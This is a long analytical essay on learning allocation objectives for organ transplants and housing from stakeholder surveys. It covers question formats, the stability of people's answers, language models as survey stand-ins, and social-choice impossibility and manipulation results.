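*FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015) divides the work differently for kidney exchange. Experts choose a broad goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible, and software works out how to reach it, a task that Dickerson and Sandholm say "humans handle poorly". The software uses records of US living-donor transplants since 1987 to estimate how good each match would be. It also learns a "potential" for each kind of patient and donor, meaning how useful they are likely to be in later matches.

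In the two-patient example, suppose Patient 1 would gain 10 from the type O heart and Patient 2 would gain 9. If Patient 1's good chance of getting another heart is worth 3, the software subtracts 3 from 10, compares 7 with 9, and allocates the heart to Patient 2, without anyone having to decide how much blood type should count.

Dickerson and Sandholm tested the system on data from a real exchange. Even when its goals sacrificed some efficiency for equity, it did better on efficiency than ordinary matching with efficiency as its only goal. This strongly supports their approach, since it means that poor planning can harm patients more than a change of goal does.

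Two papers from 2026 apply the argument to surveys. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* objects that asking people to weight criteria makes them solve an optimisation problem in their heads, and that asking them to choose between two patients misses a policy's long-term effects. Zilberstein and colleagues add that an agency can reuse answers about outcomes when donors, patients or medical practice change. For instance, better heart preservation would make an old weight on distance obsolete but would not change how much anyone values a year of life.

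A weighted score may also work poorly even with the best possible weights. In the heart allocation simulations from the paper with the two-patient example, a policy using potentials gained more life years than a composite score whose weights were chosen by software. The best policy achieved 95% of what would have been possible with perfect foresight.

The OPTN's lung committee had already set one weight by working backwards from an outcome. It gave children 20% of the lung score because an analysis suggested that this would achieve the transplant rate the committee wanted for them, and that a higher weight would add little (Messick, 2024, *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*). The survey answers had implied a higher weight for children, but without the analysis neither the community nor the committee could have known where the benefit would level off.

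### A reward or an incentive?

It is not always obvious whether a criterion is a means or an end. In early 2024 the OPTN ran a weighting exercise for heart allocation and received 702 responses. Cummiskey and colleagues (2025) reported that having been a living donor got a weight of 13.9%. Only medical urgency (37.3%) and being a child (24.3%) got more, according to the OPTN's minutes for 21 May 2024. Survival after transplant, waiting time and proximity to the donor combined got the same weight as having been a living donor.

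Someone who donated a kidney years ago does not gain more from a new heart than anyone else. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* therefore suggests that the weight on past living donation should be zero if the group of patients is fixed. A positive weight could still do good by encouraging more people to become living donors, which would increase the supply of other organs.

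But that assumes the priority exists only to help patients. According to the OPTN's minutes for 3 May 2023, a member of the heart committee said that past donors "do deserve priority". On this view, the transplant system owes past donors the priority as a reward, even if it never leads to another donation.

The two reasons justify different weights. An incentive is worth only as much as the extra donations it produces. The same minutes report that 13 past living donors were on the heart waiting list between April 1994 and July 2019, so a promise about hearts is unlikely to sway many potential kidney donors. If the incentive were the only reason, the right weight might be close to zero. But a reward is no less deserved when few people need it, and giving it to so few would have little effect on other patients.

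The 13.9% weight for past donors does not show which reason people had in mind. Committee members thought it made sense because many respondents were patients and caregivers, who would probably want to encourage donation. But in Messick's figures, patients and caregivers gave past donors 13.8%, the same as transplant hospital professionals, and the general public gave them 14.9%. The 13 committee members who took part gave them 13.7%, although the committee said it had not expected the weight to be so high.

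In the OPTN's minutes for 21 January 2025, the committee chose weights for a first computer analysis. It gave past donors 5% and raised closeness to the donor from the survey's 3% to 20%. These weights were a starting point, and the OPTN had still not settled the weights for hearts in early 2026. If the OPTN keeps the 5% weight, past donors won't be able to tell from the number whether the committee rejected the idea of a reward or doubted that the incentive would work.

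Two outcome questions could separate people's reasons for favouring past donors. In the first, two systems perform equally well, but one gives past donors priority. In the second, the priority also brings in 50 more living donors a year. Someone who wants the priority only in the second case sees it as an incentive. The heart study could not have detected either reason, because none of its six outcomes concerned past donors.

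### When all else is not equal

The heart exercise asked people which of two attributes mattered more "if all else is considered equal". If people could follow this instruction perfectly, the score would add up each patient's points correctly even though some criteria tend to go together, but they may not be able to follow it.

Suppose a respondent cares only about years of life gained, and that children gain 20 years on average from a transplant and adults gain 12. If she is asked how much weight childhood should get and takes the question literally, she should say none, because she is comparing a child and an adult who would gain the same number of years. But she may picture a typical child and give childhood 20% because children have longer to live. If the score also has a criterion for survival after transplant, it will count the same years twice. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant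 Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* argues that clinical factors are often too closely linked for anyone to judge one of them in isolation.

Dropping a criterion after respondents have weighed it can cause the opposite error. The heart committee included survival after transplant in its exercise, although it did not expect to use survival in the first version of the score and worried that including it would skew the results. A respondent might have given children a modest weight because she assumed survival would earn them points separately. If the committee then drops survival, children get fewer points than she intended. Dividing survival's 6.2% weight among the other criteria in proportion to their weights would not correct this, because only some of them are related to survival.

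Respondents' assumptions about missing details can also distort their answers to questions about cases. Freedman and colleagues left dependents out of their patient profiles, but a respondent could still have guessed that the 30-year-old had small children.

Outcome questions avoid much of this problem, because a simulator can calculate how the criteria interact. If giving priority to the sickest patients reduces life years, the simulated totals include that loss. But outcomes can also overlap. In the heart study, a transplant for a patient with type O blood from a poor area raises three of the six measures (the overall transplant rate and the rates for the two disadvantaged groups). A respondent who doesn't notice the overlap may give that transplant more weight than she means to.

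### What outcome questions leave out

A total can conceal how the system treats particular people. Both of Freedman and colleagues' algorithms matched 61.7% of pairs, so a respondent who saw only that figure would have thought them equally good, without knowing that one greatly reduced an elderly heavy drinker's chances. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, say that matching for the greatest total benefit marginalises certain classes of patients, and they look for ways to help those who are hard to match. Designers can report results for each group, but only for groups they think to include, and few people could weigh up 20 rows of figures.

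Fairness may also depend on how a system makes its decisions. One hospital might draw lots between equally needy patients while another lets a surgeon favour friends, and both might happen to produce the same survival and transplant rates for every group. A utility function based only on those rates would rank the two hospitals equally, but hardly anyone would consider them equally fair. Adding a measure of favouritism to the function would solve this particular case.

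Patient 1's position is harder to capture in a measure. The policy that saves the most life years passes her over because she is likely to get another heart. If the type A heart never comes, she may die, and she could reasonably complain that her good prospects counted against her. The policy may still be right, but respondents who see only the totals never have to consider her complaint, as they would if asked about her case.

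Statistics can also mislead people. One comparison in the heart study set fewer deaths against fewer transplants for disadvantaged patients. Option B lowered the overall transplant rate by 1.9 percentage points and the rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients by 5.5. Because the disadvantaged group is smaller, its 5.5-point drop meant 55 fewer transplants a year, compared with 95 fewer overall. The screen showed both the percentages and the numbers, so two people with the same values could have answered differently by focusing on different figures.

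Case questions are certainly easier to answer. The workers in Freedman and colleagues' study, some of whom had not finished high school, took about 15 seconds per question, though that is not long to decide who should get a kidney. Nearly half of the people who started the heart study gave up, even though it recruited from academic communities.

Outcome questions still seem the best way to set most of an objective, because questions about cases or criteria require people to predict how a whole system will behave. An agency that uses outcome questions should show respondents some of the decisions the resulting policy would make, including uncomfortable ones like Patient 1's, and change the objective if people have good reasons to reject those decisions. Criterion questions make most sense for things people value in themselves, such as rewarding past donors, as long as the question states the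 reason.

### An experiment to compare the formats

Zilberstein and colleagues asked only about outcomes, so their study cannot show that this works better than asking about cases or criteria. A proper test would randomly assign a large and varied group of people to questions about cases, criteria or outcomes, give everyone the same background information, and record how many in each group gave up.

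The first part could use values that the researchers already know. The researchers could ask participants to answer on behalf of someone who cares only about total life years, or someone who also wants past donors to come first, and pay them according to how well their answers served that person. They could then see which format came closest to recovering the known values.

In the second part, participants would answer for themselves. The researchers would turn each group's answers into a policy, run all three policies in the same simulator and count how often the policies selected different patients. If the policies rarely differed, an agency could use whichever format was cheapest. If they often differed, a new group of people would judge them without knowing which format had produced each one. These judges would need to see the overall results, a sample of individual decisions and a plain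 description of the rules, since showing them only the results would favour the policy that came from outcome questions.

The researchers could also vary the facts they give participants. If they told half of them that priority for past donors attracts no new donors, any drop in the weight that half gave to past donation would show how much of the support depended on the incentive. They could also tell half that type A hearts had become scarce. This might reasonably change how much someone thinks blood type should count, but it should not change how much she values a year of life. If answers about outcomes shifted as much as the other answers, that would be evidence against the claim that answers about outcomes reflect people's ends.

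## Whether people's answers are stable enough to learn from

Suppose a survey respondent allocates a kidney to one of two patients on Monday and to the other on Thursday, although nothing about either patient has changed. An agency that surveyed her only once would build its objective on whichever answer it got. A better question format won't help much if she has no settled preference.

### The usual model of a wavering respondent

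Most methods for learning an objective assume that each person has a fixed utility function and that her answers reveal it with some random error. In the standard logistic model, the chance that she picks option A over option B rises with A's advantage in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

With no advantage she picks A half the time, with an advantage of 1 she picks it 73% of the time, and with an advantage of 3 she picks it 95% of the time. (The Bradley–Terry model from the kidney exchange study is the same formula, with each patient's score p written as exp(u).)

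The model handles slips of attention well. But if a participant picks A half the time, fitting the model to her answers assigns A and B equal value, when she may be torn between them or may have changed her mind halfway through the survey. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) contrasts two choices about a runaway trolley. In one, the trolley can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and in the other, either your mother or 1,000 people. Someone might answer both at random, and the model would treat the two choices as equally unimportant.

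Some answers that seem inconsistent reflect a consistent priority. A respondent who wants a system to spread its burdens fairly between two groups might favour a patient from one group in the first question and from the other group in the second. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot detect some priorities of this kind, because the choice that fits such a priority in one case depends on what the system does in all the others.

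### The same kidney questions for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people change their answers. In the larger of their two studies, people recruited online chose which of two patients should get a kidney, answering 60 such questions a session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

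Three of the repeated questions had an obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three involved real trade-offs. In one, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. People gave their usual answer to this question 86% of the time, and results for the other two were similar. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

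The 86% is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Someone who answered by tossing a coin all 20 times would score about 59% on this measure, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. And if a person departs from her usual answer at random 14% of the time, any two of her answers to the same question have a 24% chance of differing. Respondents in the heart study might not have repeated some of the answers that Zilberstein and colleagues' model failed to predict.

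Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the question about Patients A and B, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. They wavered most when a model of their own priorities gave the two patients similar scores, as the logistic model predicts. This is partly good news, because it means people rarely reverse a choice they feel strongly about. However, Boerstler and colleagues point out that close questions are also the most informative about a person's weights. Almost any sensible weights would predict the answers to the easy ones.

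The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement between a person's own models comes from fitting each one to just 60 answers. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, two models of the same simulated person still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More data might therefore remove more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models.

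### What a weighted sum misses

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the US public explained their kidney allocation choices. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated a factor in a way that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. One counted only whether a patient had dependents, because they thought losing a parent was an enormous loss whether it happened to one child or two. A linear model has to give the second child as much weight as the first. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young, which makes the weight on one factor depend on another.

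Four people changed their opinions while explaining them. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then counted it as a sign of quality of life. The standard model would treat this change as error, although the participant had thought of a reason for it. Six people were unsure of some of their judgements, and some wanted information that the profiles left out.

Designers can fix some of these problems by adding a yes-or-no factor for dependents or letting one weight vary with another. But each addition requires more answers, and a designer has to know that people are using a threshold before adding one. Linear models also have some support, since many participants said that assigning weights came closest to what they were doing, even though they could not give precise numbers.

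### When people would rather toss a coin

Most surveys of this kind make people choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 60 people 15 kidney questions on which they had to pick a patient, and gave 62 others the same questions with the option of flipping a coin. The second group chose the coin for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. One might expect that such people pick at random when a survey forces them to choose, but the votes did not fit that idea:

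| How the votes were counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers ignored | 89% |
| Coin allowed, each coin answer split equally | 77% |

Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have tossed a coin chose the more popular patient when forced to decide. If they had chosen at random, the first and last rows would match. Their forced answers therefore contained some information, but did not show how reluctant they were to choose.

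That reluctance can matter. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who were also offered a coin toss chose it. A system that learned from the forced answers would let one drink a week decide who gets a kidney, when most people would rather leave the decision to chance.

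In a second study, the researchers added indecision to the logistic model by giving each possible response a score S:

P(r) = exp(S_r) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + exp(S_coin))

In one version, S_A is A's advantage in utility, S_B is the negative of that advantage, and S_coin is a fixed threshold. If the advantage and the threshold are both 1, the person picks A 47% of the time, tosses the coin 47% of the time and picks B 6% of the time. Other versions assume that people toss a coin when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when each is better in some respect.

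No single version predicted best for everyone. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the version based on close calls predicted best for 29 and the one based on two deserving patients for 22. The ordinary logistic model was best for only five, and a neural network for 30. With just 20 answers to fit each person's model, the researchers could easily have misclassified some people, but the spread suggests that people toss coins for different reasons. Someone who sees a close call may accept any tie-breaker, while someone who thinks both patients are highly deserving may not want a formula to choose between them.

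In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report that they were undecided also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, because an undecided answer shows that the options are close or that strong priorities conflict. The heart study already let people say that a comparison was too close to call, and other surveys could easily do the same.

### Changed minds and tired ones

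A larger study tried to separate real changes of view from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of kidney questions within two weeks. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. The researchers then divided participants at the median on two measures, which were how steady their answers to repeated questions were and how well models fitted to their different sessions agreed:

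| | Session models agreed more | Session models agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Models trained on a person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people in the bottom right than for the 147 in the top left. In three of four tests, the errors for the 153 also grew with the number of questions since training. An agency that used one average accuracy figure would not notice that it was representing some stakeholders much worse than others.

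People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better evidence, or getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. This would help, although people can invent a reason afterwards for a choice they made on a whim.

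Two weeks is also short compared with the life of an allocation policy. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored a set of proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point, somewhat more often up than down. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny, and the experts were not allocating anything. Still, one would expect experts to be steadier than members of the public who are thinking about kidneys for the first time.

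*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several reasons an answer may be unstable. The person may have no opinion and be answering to be polite, may be forming a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, or may have a real but weak preference. The question may also be faulty. The paper's tests include asking the same question weeks later, rewording it and changing the order of the options. Wording can matter because people are known to choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% death rate. If the weight on survival in a transplant survey depended on which figure people saw, the agency would need to fix the question before counting any answers.

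### Language models as stand-ins

Language models can answer thousands of allocation questions, but they may be poor substitutes for stakeholders because they express much less indecision than people do. When Dickerson and colleagues gave models the option of flipping a coin, the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but none became nearly as indecisive as people.

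The models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice. On the hard questions from Boerstler and colleagues' research, they often picked the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and ability to work, and less to waiting time. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient in one experiment, even if that patient drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas people sometimes made an exception.

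The models' lack of disagreement is harder to interpret. Asking one model the same question 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, and consistency isn't a fault in one person. It is a defect if an agency uses the model to represent the public, because the answers leave out the minority's view. Newer models have since surpassed those in the study, so an agency would need to repeat the comparison with the model it planned to use.

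Training on people's answers helps models predict their decisions, up to a point. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. On forced choices, training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting these people's other decisions from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, which is far simpler and easier to inspect, reached 78%. After training on data that included coin tosses, the models did start to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came on questions where the person had picked a patient. On more than 75% of the questions where the person had tossed a coin, the models didn't toss one.

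### From a manager's request to a number

A language model could instead translate what people ask for into a form that allocation software can use. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, designed a system for organisations that already have an objective they trust. Suppose a health programme's software chooses which mothers to contact, and a manager wants to favour those on low incomes slightly but cannot rewrite the formula. VORTEX keeps the original reward for helping each person and adds a bonus for her group:

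new reward = original reward + bonus

A language model reads the request and proposes the bonuses, so the manager never has to choose a weight. The existing software then works out the best allocation under the new rewards. The system compares the results with those of the previous round, describes the change in words and adds the description to the language model's instructions for the next round.

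Xiong and Tambe tested this on 800 simulated mothers, in a programme that could help up to 400 at a time. The original objective gave 22% of the help to mothers with low incomes. After a request to favour them, their share rose to 75%, but the total benefit fell. VORTEX was also more stable than an earlier method in which a language model wrote the whole objective. That method at one point lost much of the original benefit.

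Most people would not use "slightly" for a rise from 22% to 75%. The published instructions for the language model include a target of 50%, which came from the designers and not from the manager's words. Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX settles on an allocation where any gain in total benefit would move it further from the manager's preference, and any move closer to that preference would reduce total benefit. The proof assumes that the language model's feedback points in roughly the right direction and that its reading of the request corresponds to some fixed weight between the two goals. The weight therefore still exists, but the language model sets it, and many other weights would also satisfy the theorem.

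A manager could look at figures like those from one published run and say whether the result was what she had in mind. The request was to favour older mothers, and the language model proposed a bonus of 0.02 for them and a penalty of 0.01 for younger ones. The older mothers' share rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, and the total benefit fell by about 0.7%. The same bonuses gave a share of 54.0% in the next round, so a difference of 0.7 percentage points in the share is probably chance. The mothers could also say whether the result was what they wanted, but in this design only the manager's wishes count.

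### Do the errors cancel out?

Defenders of learned objectives can reply, often correctly, that random errors matter little in a large group. In the question about Patients A and B, A received 52.9% of the choices. If everyone had departed from their real preference at random 13.6% of the time, A's real support would have been about 54%, so the errors would have shrunk A's lead without reversing it. With only 52 participants, chance differences in who took part matter more than these errors.

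Averaging over many people does not remove errors that lean the same way. If undecided people pick the lighter drinker whenever a survey forces them to choose, surveying more people will make the agency more confident in the wrong weight. The Borda count tolerates random prediction errors, but it does not protect against this shared bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such a bias in a dataset of people's judgements about which requests to an AI system were harmful. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that an agency cannot assume inconsistent answers will balance out, though it does not prove that the remaining answers were better, because the people left out may also have had different values from the rest.

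Letting people inspect their own models should catch some of these errors, as it did in Pittsburgh. The kidney interviews suggest that people could correct a plain statement, such as "a second child counts as much as the first", more easily than a list of weights. An agency could also show respondents pairs of their answers that conflict and ask which one they stand by. But someone without a firm view may accept whatever the software shows her, so the agency should sometimes show people a deliberately altered model to see whether they object.

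Asking the same questions again is the most direct way to check whether answers are stable, but it is expensive and many people drop out. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study answered all 600 questions, and 132 of the 1,410 people who began the later study gave valid answers in all five sessions. Those who stay may be unusually patient or sure of their views. It would be cheaper to repeat only the questions where the choice is close, in two or three short sessions, and ask for a reason whenever an answer changes. If the person has learned a fact or thought of a new argument, the agency should normally use the later answer. If she cannot explain the change, it should treat both answers as evidence that she is undecided.

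### When to stop and when to widen the error bars

Unstable answers matter to the extent that they change who gets the resource. An agency can measure this by learning separate weights from each session and each wording of the questions, running each set of weights in the same simulator, and counting how often the people selected differ.

If the weights in the range mostly select the same people, the agency can publish the range alongside the average. In the kidney exchange study, changes in people's answers would have done little harm if they left the order of the patients the same, because the exact scores hardly affected the matches. Ordinary wavering could hardly have changed the case for reforming the old lung policy, because that policy's weight on placement efficiency was so far from what people wanted.

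If the weights produce different rankings only in close cases, the agency should admit that it cannot reliably rank those candidates. Ann and Ben, the two invented lung candidates, swapped places when an official's importance ratings changed slightly. If she gives one set of ratings in March and the other in April, her answers cannot justify putting either candidate first. The agency could draw lots between such candidates or use a separately justified tie-breaker, such as waiting time.

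The agency should not use the learned objective at all if different sessions or wordings lead to substantially different policies and respondents who have seen the conflict still cannot say which they prefer. The same applies if the average looks stable but the answers about one group of patients, such as those with disabilities, change with the wording, because the error would harm those patients. Boerstler and colleagues argue that surveys that never test whether answers change should not guide policy on matters as serious as kidney allocation. That seems right, and a retest would cost very little compared with running a transplant system. If the answers prove unstable, officials can still choose the weights themselves and defend them, but should not present them as the public's preferences.

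## Whether any aggregation rule can be fair and hard to manipulate

Even if all five stakeholders in the housing example held firm views and reported them honestly, the city would still have to choose an aggregation rule. Averaging the raw ratings selects policy B (greatest expected benefit), while the Borda count selects policy A (most urgent first). Two theorems show that, in general, no rule can treat everyone fairly and give nobody a reason to lie, although both have exceptions that an agency can use.

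### Why Arrow's conditions clash

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings people might hold, and the collective ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
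- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone puts C.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always become the collective preferences, whatever the others think.

Majority voting on each pair fails the first condition. If three people rank the policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Fioravanti and colleagues call this a Condorcet cycle. The Borda count avoids cycles but fails the third condition, which is why adding policy D to the ballot changed the winner from A to B.

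The proof works by identifying which groups can decide the collective ranking. Suppose a bloc can force A over B, meaning that the collective ranking puts A above B whenever the bloc does and everyone else disagrees. Let the bloc rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B because the bloc forces it, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must put A above C. The people outside the bloc could have ranked A and C either way, and B's position cannot affect how the collective ranking orders A and C, so the bloc can also force A over C. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.

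The second condition gives this power to everyone together. Any bloc of two or more people that has it can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and everyone outside the bloc C, A, B. The whole bloc prefers B to C, so B is collectively above C. If A is also above C, the first part alone has forced that result, since everyone else prefers C to A. If A is not above C, B must be above A, and the second part alone has forced that result. Either way, a smaller bloc has all the power. Repeating the split leads to a single person, who is a dictator.

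The theorem does not mean that every group faces a cycle. In the housing example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent ranking. Cycles also cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite. A low, medium or high weight on distance would be options of this kind. But an agency has to choose its rule before it knows people's answers.

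### What comparable utilities make possible

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that collecting numerical ratings (utilities) instead does not help if one person's ratings cannot be compared with another's. If they can be compared, the impossibility disappears. Averaging the raw ratings always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences, compares any two options using only the ratings of those two, and has no dictator.

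To average ratings, the city must compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss, while to judge each policy by its worst-off stakeholder, it must compare how well off people are. The lowest raw rating is 0 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C, so B also wins under this second rule.

Somebody has to decide how one person's ratings compare with another's, and rescaling the ratings was enough to change the winner from B to A. Sen's solution therefore shifts the hard moral choice from choosing a rule to setting a scale. That still seems an improvement, because the city can explain and defend a scale. But Sen was asking how to combine utilities that the city already knows, and a city that has to ask people for theirs faces another problem.

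### Why someone can usually gain by lying

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a second impossibility theorem in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may hold any preferences. Under such a rule, either one person always gets her favourite of those options, or someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's version covers ratings as well as rankings, so collecting utilities avoids Arrow's theorem but not this one.

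The theorem proves that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not that they are common or easy to find. To manipulate the result, a person usually needs a good idea of how others will answer. The theorem also does not apply when there are only two options, because under majority rule, voting for the option one likes less can only help it win.

Random dictatorship is another exception. The agency draws one participant by lot and follows her preferences, so nobody gains by lying. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, if people may hold any preferences, this is essentially the only lottery rule that is safe from lying and always respects a unanimous first choice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that the result does not carry over to people with linear utilities, whose possible preferences are more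 limited. They prove that if a system makes a series of choices between two options, each settled by a separate vote, nobody can gain by misreporting her weights. A city could use this method for flats with two shortlisted applicants each, but with three applicants per flat the original theorem would apply again.

### Misreporting in the housing example

Under raw averaging, B wins with 48, ahead of C with 40 and A with 36. The three stakeholders who prefer A have honest ratings of 60 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. If they instead report 100, 0 and 0, the averages become 60 for A, 36 for B and 40 for C, so A wins. A would also win if only two of them exaggerated, and one could produce a tie between A and B. The other two stakeholders cannot make B win again, because even if they both rate it at 100, its average reaches only 40. Once everyone exaggerates, the larger group's preferred policy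 wins and the ratings no longer show how much anyone cares.

Under the Borda count, honest rankings give A 6 points, B 5 and C 4. The two stakeholders who like C best can do better by ranking B above C. The totals become A 6, B 7 and C 2, so B wins, which they rate at 90 instead of 0. But the three can also misreport, by moving B to the bottom:

| | The two rank C, B, A (honest) | The two rank B, C, A |
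|---|---|---|
| The three rank A, B, C (honest) | A wins | B wins |
| The three rank A, C, B | C wins | A wins |

Each outcome gives one group a reason to change its ranking. If the three misreport and the two do not, the three end up with C, the policy they like least. The winner then depends on which group better guesses how the other will vote, and the city learns little about what either group wants.

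Other rules give nobody a reason to lie in this example. The median rating is 60 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C, so choosing the highest median selects A. The two stakeholders who dislike A cannot change any of these medians, so they have no influence on the result. A random dictatorship chooses A with 60% probability and C with 40%. It never chooses B, although B has the highest average, so the expected average rating falls from 48 to 37.6.

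Lying takes more effort when people answer dozens of questions about individual cases, as they did in the Pittsburgh food project. But a volunteer there who wanted short drives could still have picked the nearer charity every time.

### Averages that contradict one another

When an agency needs a single number, such as a cap on travel distance or the limit on racial gaps in housing, people can move the mean by exaggerating, but not the median. Someone who wants a cap above the median could move it only by answering below it, which could only lower the cap. Using the median therefore gives people no reason to misreport, as long as everyone prefers a cap closer to their own ideal.

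Problems begin when the agency needs several numbers that have to fit together. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and co-authors studied this in papers from 2015 and 2016 on "societal tradeoffs", such as how many bags of rubbish do as much harm as burning a gallon of petrol. Feffer and colleagues cite this work among proposals for median-based rules that discourage lying. An invented example about organ allocation shows the difficulty:

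| | Years of waiting worth 1 year of life | Miles worth 1 year of waiting | Miles worth 1 year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Second respondent | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Third respondent | 2 | 300 | 600 |
| Mean | 2.33 | 267 | 467 |
| Median | 2 | 300 | 400 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 229 | 458 |

Each respondent is consistent, since the first two numbers in her row multiply to give the third, but the means and medians are not. With the means, a year of life is worth 467 miles directly, but about 622 miles if it is first converted into waiting time. With the medians, the figures are 400 and 600 miles. An agency that used these figures could rank the same two patients in either order, depending on which exchange rates it applied.

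The geometric mean, which multiplies the three answers and takes the cube root, keeps the rates consistent, but one extreme answer can still move it. Conitzer and co-authors proposed choosing a consistent set of rates as close as possible to everyone's answers on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a rate counts as much as halving it. The heart transplant study avoided inconsistent rates more simply by averaging people's weights instead of their exchange rates, since any single set of weights implies rates that agree with one another.

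Taking the median of each weight separately does not work as well. If three people each put all their weight on a different criterion, the median for every criterion is 0. Rescaling the medians to add up to 1 can also bring back the incentive to lie, because a change to one weight then affects all the others. Feffer and colleagues add that groups can coordinate to manipulate separate medians even when individuals cannot.

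### The vote hidden in pooled comparisons

Some designers adopt an aggregation rule without deliberately choosing it or realising that they have. In the kidney exchange study, Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers of all 289 workers and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to them. Companies that make chatbots do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, when they train a model on many people's comparisons of its replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count if every pair comes up equally often and the model can give each option any score.

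The reason lies in how the software finds the best fit. It adjusts the scores s until, for each option a, the wins the model predicts match the wins in the data:

Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b))) = Σ_b (share of answers preferring a to b)

The sums run over every other option b. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have had more actual wins. This is why the eight kidney patients' scores followed the same order as their shares of comparisons won. An option's share of wins is its Borda count on a different scale.

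In the housing example, A wins 60% of its pooled comparisons, B 50% and C 40%. A's fitted score is about 0.27 above B's, and B's is about 0.27 above C's. The city would get A, even if it thought it was estimating how much the stakeholders value each policy.

More data would not help. Suppose the two stakeholders who like C best had rated B at 10 instead of 90. Their comparisons would be the same, but C would have the highest average instead of B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. The fitted scores do follow the averages if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option. That condition is least likely to hold when a policy matters enormously to a few people.

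Choosing a fitting formula therefore also means choosing a voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives formulas that correspond to several other rules, so a designer who dislikes the Borda count can replace it.

### When the fitted weights ignore a unanimous preference

The Borda count never ranks A below B when everyone prefers A to B. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that even this guarantee can fail when the model is a weighted sum of criteria, as it is in most of the allocation studies.

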